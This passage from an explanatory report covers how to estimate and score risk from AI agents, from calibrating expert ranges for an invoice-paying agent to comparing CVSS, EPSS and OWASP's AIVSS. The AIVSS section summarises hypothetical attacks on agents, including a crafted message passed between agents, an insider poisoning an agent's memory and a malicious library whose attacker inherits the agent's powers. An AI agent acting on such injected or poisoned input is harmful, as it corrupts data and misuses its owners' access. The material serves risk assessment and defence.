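- The new range runs from 1.29/3.65 ≈ 0.35 to 1.29 × 3.65 ≈ 4.7.

The top of the range is now about 13 times the bottom, up from 2.9 times.

For later calculations, the company needs a full distribution. A *gamma distribution* is convenient for a rate because it excludes negative values and is easy to update with incident counts. Its mean is its shape parameter divided by its rate parameter. With shape 2 and rate 1, measured in incidents per 100,000 invoices, the mean is 2 and the middle 90% runs from 0.36 to 4.7, which almost exactly matches the widened range. The fit is less close at the median, which is 1.7 instead of 1.29. This makes the distribution slightly more pessimistic, which is tolerable for a safety estimate. The company uses this distribution as its prior. A much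 narrower prior would give too little weight to the incident data when they arrive.

The factor of 2.44 is very uncertain. With five hits in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from 19% to 81%, which corresponds to factors from about 7 down to 1.2. The calculation also treats the ten questions as independent. If the five misses all concerned bank recoveries and came from one shared misunderstanding, they are closer to one mistake than to five. More seed questions on a wider range of topics would help with both problems.

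The correction also assumes that the experts are as overconfident about the agent as they were about the seed questions. They may be more overconfident about the agent, because it is new and the seed questions probably concern more familiar things. The correction also works only if the experts don't anticipate it. An expert who expects the analyst to more than double the width of a range might give a narrower one to compensate.

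Finally, widening a range doesn't move its centre, so if the truth tends to lie on one side of the estimates, the analyst should move the range as well. In a panel on Dutch office rents, Cooke and Goossens found that only 4 of the 16 true values lay above the equal-weight combination's medians. This was the main reason for its poor calibration score, even though its medians were slightly closer to the truth than those of the performance-weighted combination. The invoice panel's misses were split two below and three above, so the company has no reason to move its range. Five misses on the same side would suggest a bias, since that would happen by chance only one time in 16 if each side were equally likely.

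### Estimates that later met outcomes

Estimates of the same risk can differ widely within one organisation. In an appendix to the 1986 report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the very low ones. The Shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about 1 in 68. At 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it is about one in a million. The engineers' figure could well have been right, but the lowest estimates were so far off that modestly widening their uncertainty ranges would not have covered the error.

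The 1975 US *Reactor Safety Study* is harder to judge. It estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, when American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total, but they have since accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt at a commercial plant. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years is about 18%, so the record doesn't refute the central estimate. The study's error bounds were a clearer weakness. In 1978, a review group led by physicist Harold Lewis told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the bounds were much too narrow, though it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

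Shuttles failed often enough in 135 flights to rule out the managers' figure, but decades of reactor operation have not been enough to confirm or reject the central estimate for core melts.

### The record of AI forecasts

There is no comparable record of experts estimating how often AI agents cause harm, but there is one for forecasts of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

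| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
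| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts of test scores were higher than most people's but still far too low. Three of his formal forecasts are within his stated intervals, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters were broadly right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

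Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 percentage points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

Todd's misses have a common cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that had begun in 2024. Todd often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends, and progress then followed the faster one. Because a mistake about a single trend pushes many forecasts in the same direction, a long list of misses may contain little more evidence than one or two. Wider ranges would have caught more of the outcomes, but moving the forecasts up was the better correction. He did this by the end of 2025, and his later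 forecasts were more accurate.

This record is a reason to doubt expert estimates about AI that are more than a year old, but it doesn't show whether an estimate of harm is likely to be too high or too low. People who underestimated AI's abilities may have overestimated how often the invoice agent would pay a forged invoice, because a more capable agent should be better at spotting one. They may also have underestimated the skill of forgers who use AI. The company therefore shouldn't simply raise its estimate for the agent because of this record.

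### A coherence check on 24 AI risks

When neither seed questions nor outcomes are available, an analyst can still check whether a set of estimates makes sense together. One good example is the set in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a three-round Delphi with 272 experts run between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy.

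On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. It rises to about 93% if we use the published figures for the five most severe risks, keep the other 13 at 10%, and add the six risks below 10% at 5% each.

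Saeri and colleagues warn against using the figures for individual risks to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask experts for that chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The risk categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and a race between developers could cause either. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for a single risk.

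But overlap can't explain everything. The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent, and here that sum is at least 2.5. If the overall chance of any catastrophe were 25%, futures with a catastrophe would have to include catastrophes in at least ten of the 24 categories on average. A major war involving AI might cause nearly that many, but catastrophic harm from job losses or environmental damage, for example, would often happen separately.

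A later survey suggests that other forecasters would put the overall chance much lower than 85%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth wave of LEAP, experts and superforecasters considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The death threshold is 20,000 times lower than in the Delphi study, yet both groups gave at most a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031.

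The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi categories also cover gradual harms, which an expert could reasonably add up over five years. The $100 billion threshold is fairly low if harms are counted that way. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, which would exceed $100 billion over five years at the same rate. AI caused only some of those losses, but an expert who counted all crime involving AI might reach the threshold without imagining any disaster. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind.

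The choice of experts may also affect the estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The ranking of the risks may still be useful, but multiplying or adding the percentages as if they were measured rates would be a mistake.

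The invoice company can run a similar check before it accepts its own numbers. It could ask the experts for separate rates of loss from forged invoices, duplicate payments and altered bank details, and for the total rate, telling them to count each lost payment in only one category. If the separate rates add up to 6 per 100,000 but the experts directly estimate the total at 1.3, they need to discuss the question again.

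## CVSS: a severity score built by committee and later compared with attacks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws in software and hardware from 0 to 10. A committee first built it from judgment, much as a small panel set the invoice agent's prior, but researchers have since compared its scores with records of attacks.

Companies use the score to decide what to fix first, because testing and installing a patch takes staff time. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites research in which companies fixed about 16% of their flaws a month, and an estimate that attackers have been seen using only about 5% of published flaws. A company that could identify those 5% in advance would have time to fix them all.

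### A committee without attack data

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes the history of CVSS. In 2003, an advisory council to the US government commissioned a group of security experts to design a common severity score. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, took over responsibility for the score in 2005 and maintains it through a committee of volunteers.

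The committee relied on opinion because there was no "ground truth" on which to base the measurements, according to NIST (2022), the US standards institute. Assessors could describe what a flaw would let an attacker do, but they had no general record of which flaws attackers had used.

*CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) reports that the first version had no broad outside review and that its users soon found problems. For the second version, the committee compared how different organisations scored the same flaws and then voted on changes. One vote added a middle level of attack complexity and lowered the multiplier for the most complex attacks from 0.8 to 0.6. The committee also rescored old flaws whose importance had become clear. This checked the scores informally against experience, but nobody fitted the multipliers to counts of attacks.

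### The version 3.1 formula

FIRST published CVSS version 3.0 in 2015 and version 3.1, which has the same base formula, in 2019. An assessor picks a level for each of eight metrics, and for seven of them each level has a numeric value.

| Metric | Levels and their numbers |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
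| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | High loss 0.56, low loss 0.22, none 0 |

Scope is "changed" when the attack can affect systems beyond the security authority of the flawed component. In that case, the numbers for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5. For unchanged scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* amount to this:

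- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place, or 0 if the impact is 0

One example is a flaw that an attacker can use over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user. Its scope is unchanged, and it causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

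- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89
- Base score = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

If a user first had to open a file, the score would be 8.8. If the attacker needed local access instead, it would be 8.4. If the scope changed, the impact formula would include a term raised to the 15th power and the sum would be multiplied by 1.08, raising this flaw's score to the maximum of 10.

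The constants come from curve fitting. In 2014 and 2015, the committee described a set of real flaws using the metrics and labelled each one Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical. Each label had a target score range, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High. The committee then hired mathematicians to find a formula that would put each flaw in its range. They could not find one that worked for every flaw, so the specification allows for a deviation of up to 0.5 points. The 0.85 for a network attack is therefore a number that helped the formula reproduce the committee's labels, not a probability, although exploitability looks like a product of probabilities.

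The committee did not publish the data needed to repeat this exercise, so Mell and colleagues ran a new test. Twelve committee members compared pairs of *vectors*, each a combination of levels for the eight metrics. The 66 vectors in the test covered 90% of the flaws scored under version 3.1 in the US National Vulnerability Database. A voting algorithm merged the 12 rankings into one, and the researchers looked for the scores closest to CVSS that were consistent with the merged ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

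The formula thus works as the committee intended, at least for common flaws. But the test favored CVSS. The researchers chose the consistent scores nearest to CVSS, and the experts, though told to ignore existing scores, belonged to the committee that maintains CVSS. Mell and colleagues also note that nobody has formally checked the formula on the other 2,430 vectors that score above zero.

### Version 4.0: a ranking instead of a formula

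In version 4.0, released in 2023, FIRST abandoned the formula. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers used six groups of metrics, each with two or three levels, to sort about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of similar severity. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* gives the rule for one group. A flaw is at the top level if an attacker can use it over a network, without privileges and without a user's help. It is at the middle level if one or two of these conditions hold and the attack does not need physical access. All other flaws are at the bottom level.

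Experts compared vectors representing the sets, and the developers calculated an order from least to most severe. Experts then decided where in this order Medium should become High and High should become Critical. Finally, the developers spread the sets in each band across that band's scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High.

The result is a lookup table with one score per set, which applies to the most severe vectors in the set. The calculator interpolates slightly lower scores for the other vectors. For each group of metrics, it works out how far the vector lies between the top of its set and the next set down, as a fraction, and multiplies that fraction by the difference between the two sets' scores. If a set scores 8.7 and the next one down scores 8.1, a vector halfway between them gets a reduction of 0.3 for that group. The calculator then subtracts the average of these reductions from the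 set's score.

Asking experts to compare flaws is a better use of their judgment, because people find it easier to say which of two flaws is worse than to defend a multiplier of 0.62. But the scale is still ordinal, and the ranking still comes from opinion. Users can lower a score if they find no sign of attacks, but the default assumes the worst case, and experts also decided how much this information should change the score.

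### How far assessors agree

The 12 CVSS experts in Mell and colleagues' study worked from identical descriptions, but on average two of them disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs of vectors. They ranked the vectors in opposite orders for 14.4% of the pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one of the two considered the pair equal. One of the 12 repeated the exercise and differed from their first answers on 27.9% of the pairs.

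Assessors in ordinary work have a harder job, because they must first choose the levels from a written description of the flaw. Wunder and colleagues tested this by surveying 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). The users disagreed about particular metrics even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again about nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS scoring inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

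A single disagreement can change a flaw's severity rating. If two assessors disagree only about whether exploiting the flaw in the worked example requires a user to do something, one will score it 9.8 (Critical) and the other 8.8 (High).

Hiring more experienced assessors may not solve this. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) describes an experiment in which people with different training and professional experience assessed 30 flaws, drawn at random from the 100 that the committee had used to define the standard. A person's mix of skills, including knowledge of the affected system, mattered more than years of experience or formal specialisation.

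### High scores and later attacks

Allodi and Massacci made an early comparison of CVSS scores with attacks in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013). They used the case-control design that linked smoking to lung cancer. Their cases were flaws that appeared in the security company Symantec's records of real attacks. They compared these with flaws from the national database, a public collection of exploit code, and the attack kits that criminals trade. They matched the samples to the cases on affected software, year and type of impact, and repeated the sampling 400 times.

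They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score barely reduced the risk of attack. Fixing flaws that had public exploit code worked somewhat better. Fixing flaws used in criminal attack kits worked much better, and they compared the benefit to that of wearing a seat belt.

The matching was necessary because Symantec's records might cover some products and years better than others. But the researchers also matched flaws on impact, which makes up more than half of a high CVSS score, so the score could predict attacks only through its exploitability metrics. The result is therefore strong evidence against those metrics and weaker evidence against the score as a whole.

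Later researchers dropped the matching and asked what would happen if a company fixed every flaw scored 7 or higher. They reported three quantities. *Effort* is the share of all flaws the company would have to fix. *Coverage* is the share of attacked flaws it would fix in time. *Precision* is the share of its fixes that went to flaws attackers then used. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) puts the rule's precision at about 5% to 7% and its coverage at about 45% to 65%.

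FIRST's *The EPSS Model* has fuller figures for October 2023. Of 139,473 flaws with a CVSS version 3 score, 80,024 scored 7 or higher. There was attack activity against 3,852 of the full 139,473 in the next 30 days. Fixing every flaw that scored 7 or higher would have covered 82.2% of the attacked flaws, but only 4.0% of the fixes would have gone to attacked flaws, compared with 2.8% if flaws had been picked at random.

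Scores at the top of the scale predict attacks better. According to Empirical Security's *Performance*, flaws scored 9.8 or higher made up 10% of all flaws in the first five months of 2026 and 30% of those attacked within 30 days. That is three times the share expected by chance, so CVSS does somewhat distinguish the flaws that get attacked, but too weakly to keep a company from spending most of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks.

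### EPSS: a score trained on attacks

The figures above come from people who built an alternative to CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS gives each published flaw a probability, updated daily, that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. The original version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019), predicted attacks within a year of a flaw's publication. FIRST now publishes both EPSS and CVSS, and Empirical Security, the company of EPSS co-creator Jay Jacobs, supports the model's development.

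The outcome data come from decoy systems, sensors on company networks and software on individual machines. They record attempted attacks, including failed ones. Each record has a date because attackers may target a flaw for a few weeks and then ignore it.

According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions, public exploit code and the CVSS metrics. EPSS therefore still uses the committee's factors, but an algorithm learns their weights from attack records. To test a model, the developers train it on 12 months of data ending two months ago, then compare its predictions with data from the two months since.

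The first version had 16 inputs and could run in a spreadsheet. The third, from 2023, had 1,477 inputs. *SecScore* (2024) collects the versions' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and coverage and has a maximum of 1. F1 rose from 0.299 in the first version to 0.451 in the second and 0.728 in the third.

FIRST's figures for October 2023 and those in Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from March 2025, allow a direct comparison with the CVSS rule:

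| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023: CVSS 7 or higher | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| October 2023: EPSS (version 3) 10% or higher | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| March 2025: CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| March 2025: EPSS version 4, cut-off set for similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

The 2025 comparison is fairer because it holds coverage steady. A company using EPSS would have covered about as many attacked flaws as one using CVSS, with less than an eighth of the work.

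EPSS version 5, the current version, dates from 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. The announcement doesn't compare version 5's precision and coverage with those of a CVSS cut-off, but version 5 would presumably beat version 4 on both.

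EPSS scores are probabilities, so the developers can also check their calibration. According to Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction*, version 4 makes more than 250,000 forecasts at a time, which the developers can plot against what happened. CVSS scores cannot be checked this way because a score such as 9.8 is not an estimate of how often anything occurs.

EPSS had a smaller and less certain lead over CVSS in an outside test. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that flaws had 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% of flaws by each score and counted how many the US government added to its list of known exploited flaws in the next 180 days. Of the 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, 40 were later added. The top 5% by EPSS (version 4) included 16 of them and the top 5% by CVSS included 5, while a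 random 5% would have included about 2. Of the 15,141 flaws from the first quarter of 2026, 11 were added, with 4 in the top 5% by CVSS and 3 in the top 5% by EPSS.

The second result is weak evidence because it rests on only 11 flaws and so many CVSS scores are tied. The vector in the worked example above was the most common in the national database in early 2021, with 14% of the scored flaws. In the 2025 group, CVSS alone could fill only 241 of the 1,919 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the other 1,678 from the flaws tied at 9.8, taking the earliest published first. Depending on how the ties were broken, the CVSS total could have been at most 9 for 2025 and anywhere from 1 to 5 for early 2026.

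More importantly, both systems missed 21 of the 40 flaws in 2025. EPSS covered 40% of them, far below the 75% its developers reported. Much of the difference probably comes from the test, which left out flaws already known to be exploited and counted official listings over six months instead of exploitation attempts over 30 days. A company that uses EPSS to predict a different outcome should expect worse results than the published ones.

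EPSS is also harder to inspect than CVSS, whose version 3.1 scores anyone can calculate by hand. In 2022 CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the data and workings of EPSS were closed even to most members of the FIRST group responsible for it, and that a few donors could withdraw the data at any time.

### Records of past attacks

EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the future, and its developers deliberately leave the flaw's own history of attacks out of the inputs. Mell and Spring conclude that these probabilities are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. FIRST advises that evidence of exploitation should override the score.

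The best-known source of such evidence is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the government list that Martinuz and Ceravolo used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency adds a flaw if it has an official identifier, attackers have exploited it, a fix or workaround exists, and it matters to federal systems or critical infrastructure. Federal agencies must then deal with it, usually within two weeks. In December 2024, the catalogue had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all published flaws. The catalogue reliably identifies flaws that attackers have exploited, but a flaw's absence from it is weak evidence that the flaw is safe.

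Mell and Spring's proposal, published by NIST in May 2025, is to estimate from old EPSS scores how likely it is that a flaw has already been exploited. They call the result LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". They divide the time since publication into 30-day windows and take the EPSS score p from the start of each, reducing it in proportion if the last window is shorter. The chance of no observed attack in any window is the product of the chances for each one, so:

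LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For a flaw in a WordPress plugin, EPSS never exceeded 0.16 across 20 windows, but LEV was 0.70. LEV is a lower bound because past attacks make further ones more likely, and EPSS does not account for this.

That holds only if the EPSS scores are otherwise right, and small errors accumulate. If the true chance of attack is 2% per window but the EPSS score is 5%, then after 20 windows LEV is 64% when it should be 33%. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the margin of error is unknown, since the attack data needed to measure it are not public. In their test, less than 60% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue had an LEV above even 0.1. They recommend LEV as a supplement to such lists, for example to find flaws that may be missing. It seems too untested for anything more.

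### Severity or risk

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC published the best-known criticism of the CVSS formula in 2018 and developed it in 2021. They objected that the specification converts ordered levels, such as "low" and "high", into numbers without justifying either the numbers or the formula that combines them. For example, a loss of confidentiality is scored as 0.56 and an adjacent-network attack as 0.62, so a change in one can offset a change in the other, though nobody has shown that the two are comparable.

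Mell and colleagues, with the same Jonathan Spring as second author, accept most of this. They agree that such arithmetic is usually invalid and that the committee created the formula in private. But they argue that users mainly need a ranking, so the formula can be a black box if it ranks flaws as experts would. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't justify averaging CVSS scores or multiplying them by a probability.

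The other dispute is about what CVSS measures. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that Manion, one of Spring's co-authors, thinks too many organisations treat the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them. Defenders blame the users for this. FIRST's user guide states that the base score measures severity, not risk, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop that most complaints come from people who misunderstand what CVSS is for and treat it as a complete solution.

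The defenders are right about what the documents say. A precision of 4% refutes the policy of fixing everything scored 7 or higher on the grounds that those flaws are the most likely to be attacked. It does not refute CVSS as a severity score, because a flaw can be severe without attracting attackers. Testing CVSS as a severity score would require comparing the scores with the damage attacks did. None of the studies above made that comparison. Mell and colleagues compared the scores with expert opinion, and the others counted attacks or listings.

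FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that EPSS, by contrast, covers only the threat, and that a full risk analysis needs other information, such as what an attack would cost. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared CVSS, EPSS and two other systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found that only five ranked in the top 100 of all four. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things.

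### Two scores side by side

FIRST still bases CVSS on expert judgment, although its *What is EPSS?* presents EPSS as a replacement for subjective judgments of severity. When FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in 2023, EPSS was already in its third version and there were years of attack data, but the CVSS developers again asked experts to rank the flaws. CVSS was never refitted to attacks, and EPSS, which was fitted to them, remains a separate score.

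It makes sense to keep the severity score separate from attack data, because attack counts can't show how much damage a flaw would do, and a severity rating that changed every day would be awkward to write into contracts and deadlines. The drawback is that each company has to combine the two scores itself.

A company rating AI agents should expect the same split if it starts with a points score such as AIVSS, which builds on CVSS. The score won't be corrected to match incidents unless someone decides in advance to refit it, and refitting takes data. In early 2025, the EPSS developers were seeing attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, while the company with the invoice agent may lose a handful of payments a year. To refit its score, the company would have to pool its records with those of other companies that define incidents and measure exposure in the same way.

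The company should also keep the dated rating for each factor, along with the total score. The national database stores the whole CVSS vector for each flaw, so the EPSS developers could reuse the committee's factors while discarding its weights. If the company records only a "7.4" for the invoice agent, nobody can later find out which factors predicted the losses.

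## AIVSS: a points score for AI agents

CVSS has no metric for how much software can do on its own. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed composite risk score for AI systems, responds to the same gap.

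In OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), assessors rate a list of factors and a fixed formula combines the ratings into a points score. Project leader Ken Huang writes in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that more than 100 people worked on the first release, version 0.5. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, and it was still the current version when Westcott (2026) reviewed it that July in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*.

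### Ten ratings and a formula

An assessor first gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools |
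| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for looking things up | Natural-language prompts drive actions |
| Context | None | A few narrow signals | Broad data about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Variation within strict limits | High variation, weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within one session | Long-term memory |
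| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, and the formula is:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
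- AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place

The threat multiplier is 0.50 if nobody knows of a way to exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 1.00 if attackers are using it. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Assessors use a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00 unless they have evidence for other values. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS, with High starting at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

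The invoice agent pays without a person's approval, so its autonomy is clearly 1. Its tools are harder to rate. It can send only one kind of instruction to the bank, which suggests 0.5, but an assessor might consider any power to move money broad enough for a 1. The base score also leaves out how much money is at risk, which the company most wants to know. CVSS has no metric for money, so the same flaw gets the same base score whether the average invoice is for $200 or $200,000.

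### One case under different judgments

OWASP works through ten hypothetical cases. In the one on cascading failures, an attacker sends a crafted message to a customer-service agent, which passes it to other agents. The other agents then enter error states, corrupting data and interrupting the service. The CVSS base score is 7.1. OWASP rates six factors at 1 and the other four at 0.5, so the factors add up to 8.

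- Uplift = (10 − 7.1) × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 2.25
- AIVSS = (7.1 + 2.25) × 1.00 ≈ 9.35, which rounds to 9.4 because the unrounded total is slightly higher

Changing one judgment at a time gives these scores:

| Judgment | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ratings | 9.4 | Critical |
| Factor sum of 7 | 9.1 | Critical |
| Factor sum of 6.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Factor sum of 6 | 8.8 | High |
| No known exploit | 8.3 | High |
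| Attackers are using the flaw | 9.4 | Critical |
| Partial mitigation | 7.8 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 6.3 | Medium |

Lowering three of the ten ratings by half a point each would move the case from Critical to High. Assessors could easily disagree by that much, since OWASP's own ratings have changed by far more. Both versions of AIVSS include a case in which an attacker plants malicious code in a software library that an agent uses. In version 0.5, OWASP gave this case a factor sum of 1 because it considered the agent merely the victim of an ordinary software attack. In version 0.8 the sum is 6.5, partly because the attacker would inherit the agent's powers. Nine of the ten factors are the same in both versions, and the one that OWASP replaced contributed nothing to either sum. Both readings of the case are defensible and the rubric permits both, so the score depends heavily on the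 assessor's judgment.

The mitigation factor has an even larger effect. OWASP calls the CVSS base the "baseline risk floor", but strong mitigation lowers the score in this case to 6.3, below its base of 7.1. OWASP sets the lowest factor at 0.67 on the grounds that no safeguard can remove all the risk that an agent's abilities add. But the formula applies the factor to the whole score, including the part from the flaw itself. If it applied only to the uplift, the result would be 8.6. Reducing the base can make sense, because a filter that blocks crafted messages also makes the flaw harder to exploit, but it contradicts OWASP's description of the base as a floor.

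Strong mitigation lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong mitigation can be rated High or Critical. If a company requires extra review for High scores, an assessor's choice among three mitigation levels could determine whether a flaw gets that review. However, OWASP sets a demanding standard for "strong" mitigation, requiring validated safeguards that work reliably in real use. The same safeguard can also lower the score twice. If a person must approve each payment, the autonomy rating falls to 0, and an assessor might also count the approval as mitigation.

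The 0.67 value has no data behind it. OWASP calls it a "provisional anchor" that the framework's designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work. The threat multiplier for a flaw with no known exploit also rests on judgment. OWASP suggested 0.91 in version 0.5 and chose 0.50 for version 0.8. In the cascading-failure case, this change lowers the score from 9.2 to 8.3.

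### How little an attack changes the score

When attackers start using a flaw that had only been demonstrated, the threat multiplier rises from 0.97 to 1.00. The cascading-failure case goes from 9.35 to 9.42 before rounding, so its published score stays at 9.4. The same change leaves the scores of five of OWASP's ten cases unchanged and raises the other five by 0.1. One of those five, in which an insider poisons an agent's memory, moves from 8.9 to 9.0 and becomes Critical, but only because 8.95 rounds up. Before rounding, no flaw's score can rise by more than 0.3.

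OWASP made the difference small on purpose. Many attacks on agents are written in ordinary sentences and need no programming, and AI can quickly turn a published demonstration into a working attack. Treating a demonstrated flaw as urgent is therefore reasonable even before anyone has used it in a real attack.

The drawback is that the score barely changes with experience. The multiplier is 1.00 whether there has been one attack or a thousand. The formula doesn't include exposure, so a million invoices without a loss would not lower the score. In the cascading-failure case, the score rises from 8.3 to 9.4 once a researcher publishes the first demonstration, and real losses afterwards don't raise it further. To take its incidents into account, a company would have to change the ratings or the formula, or keep a separate estimate of the harm rate.

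### Most scores end up near the top

The CVSS base scores in OWASP's ten cases run from 2.1 to 9.4. Three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, the scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High.

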